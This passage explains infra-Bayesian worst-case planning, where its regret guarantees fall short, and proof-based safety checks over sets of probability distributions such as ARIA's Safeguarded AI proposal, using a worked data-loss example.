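Critics of worst-case planning object that the worst case can always be absurd. For example, a person who assumes the worst would expect a fatal stroke in the next minute and have no reason to plan for tomorrow. Proponents of infra-Bayesianism reply that a hypothesis can put an upper limit on the chance of a stroke, and the agent can learn that the limit holds. The agent then assumes the worst only about what its hypotheses leave open. This answers the objection if the designers supply hypotheses that are true and set informative limits.

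The engineers could easily choose a false hypothesis. Suppose they replace their hypothesis about sessions with a similar one about tasks, that each task has at least a 90% chance of success whatever happened before. The library fault contradicts this, because after one task fails in a faulty session, every later task in that session fails too. If none of the engineers' other hypotheses allows for such a session, the guarantee no longer applies. Infra-Bayesianism needs only a true partial description of the world, a much weaker condition than realizability, but designers can still fail to meet it. They can always add a hypothesis that allows anything, but the resulting guarantee would promise almost nothing.

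The regret guarantees are also poorly suited to catastrophes. If each reward is between 0 and 1, a regret of 1,000 over a million rounds could mean 1,000 rounds that each lost the full reward. This is a small average loss if every round starts afresh, but an irreversible disaster may leave no later rounds in which to recover. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism*, a review from 2023, called the general guarantees then available "pretty weak". Later results are much stronger for repeated decisions, but they don't remove the need to avoid fatal experiments.

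Today's leading AI systems are trained neural networks, which do not keep an explicit list of credal sets or choose actions by calculating worst cases over them. The theorems therefore don't apply directly. To use them, researchers would have to show that training can produce something close enough to an infra-Bayesian agent, or build a separate planner around the network.

### Proofs that cover every distribution in a set

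Credal sets could also help to check AI systems that do not reason this way themselves. David Dalrymple, who designed the Safeguarded AI programme at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, has proposed that people and AI tools build an explicit model of the environment in which a system will work. Where nobody knows the right probabilities, the model would contain a set of possible distributions. Before acting, the system would have to prove that its plan meets a stated safety requirement under every distribution in the set, and a simpler program would check the proof. The agency also helped to fund Appel and Kosoy's work, as well as Kosoy and Pathak's.

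Suppose the company's model assumes that a session has at most a 10% chance of failing, for any reason, and that when it does, a backup system has at most a 1% chance of failing. These assumptions prove that the chance of losing a customer's data is at most 0.1 × 0.01, or 0.1%, under every distribution in the model. The proof covers even faults that nobody has identified. But if the backup shares a faulty library with the main system, both fail together and the real chance could be as high as 10%. A program that checked only the proof would still approve the plan, so the engineers would have to test the assumption about the backup separately.
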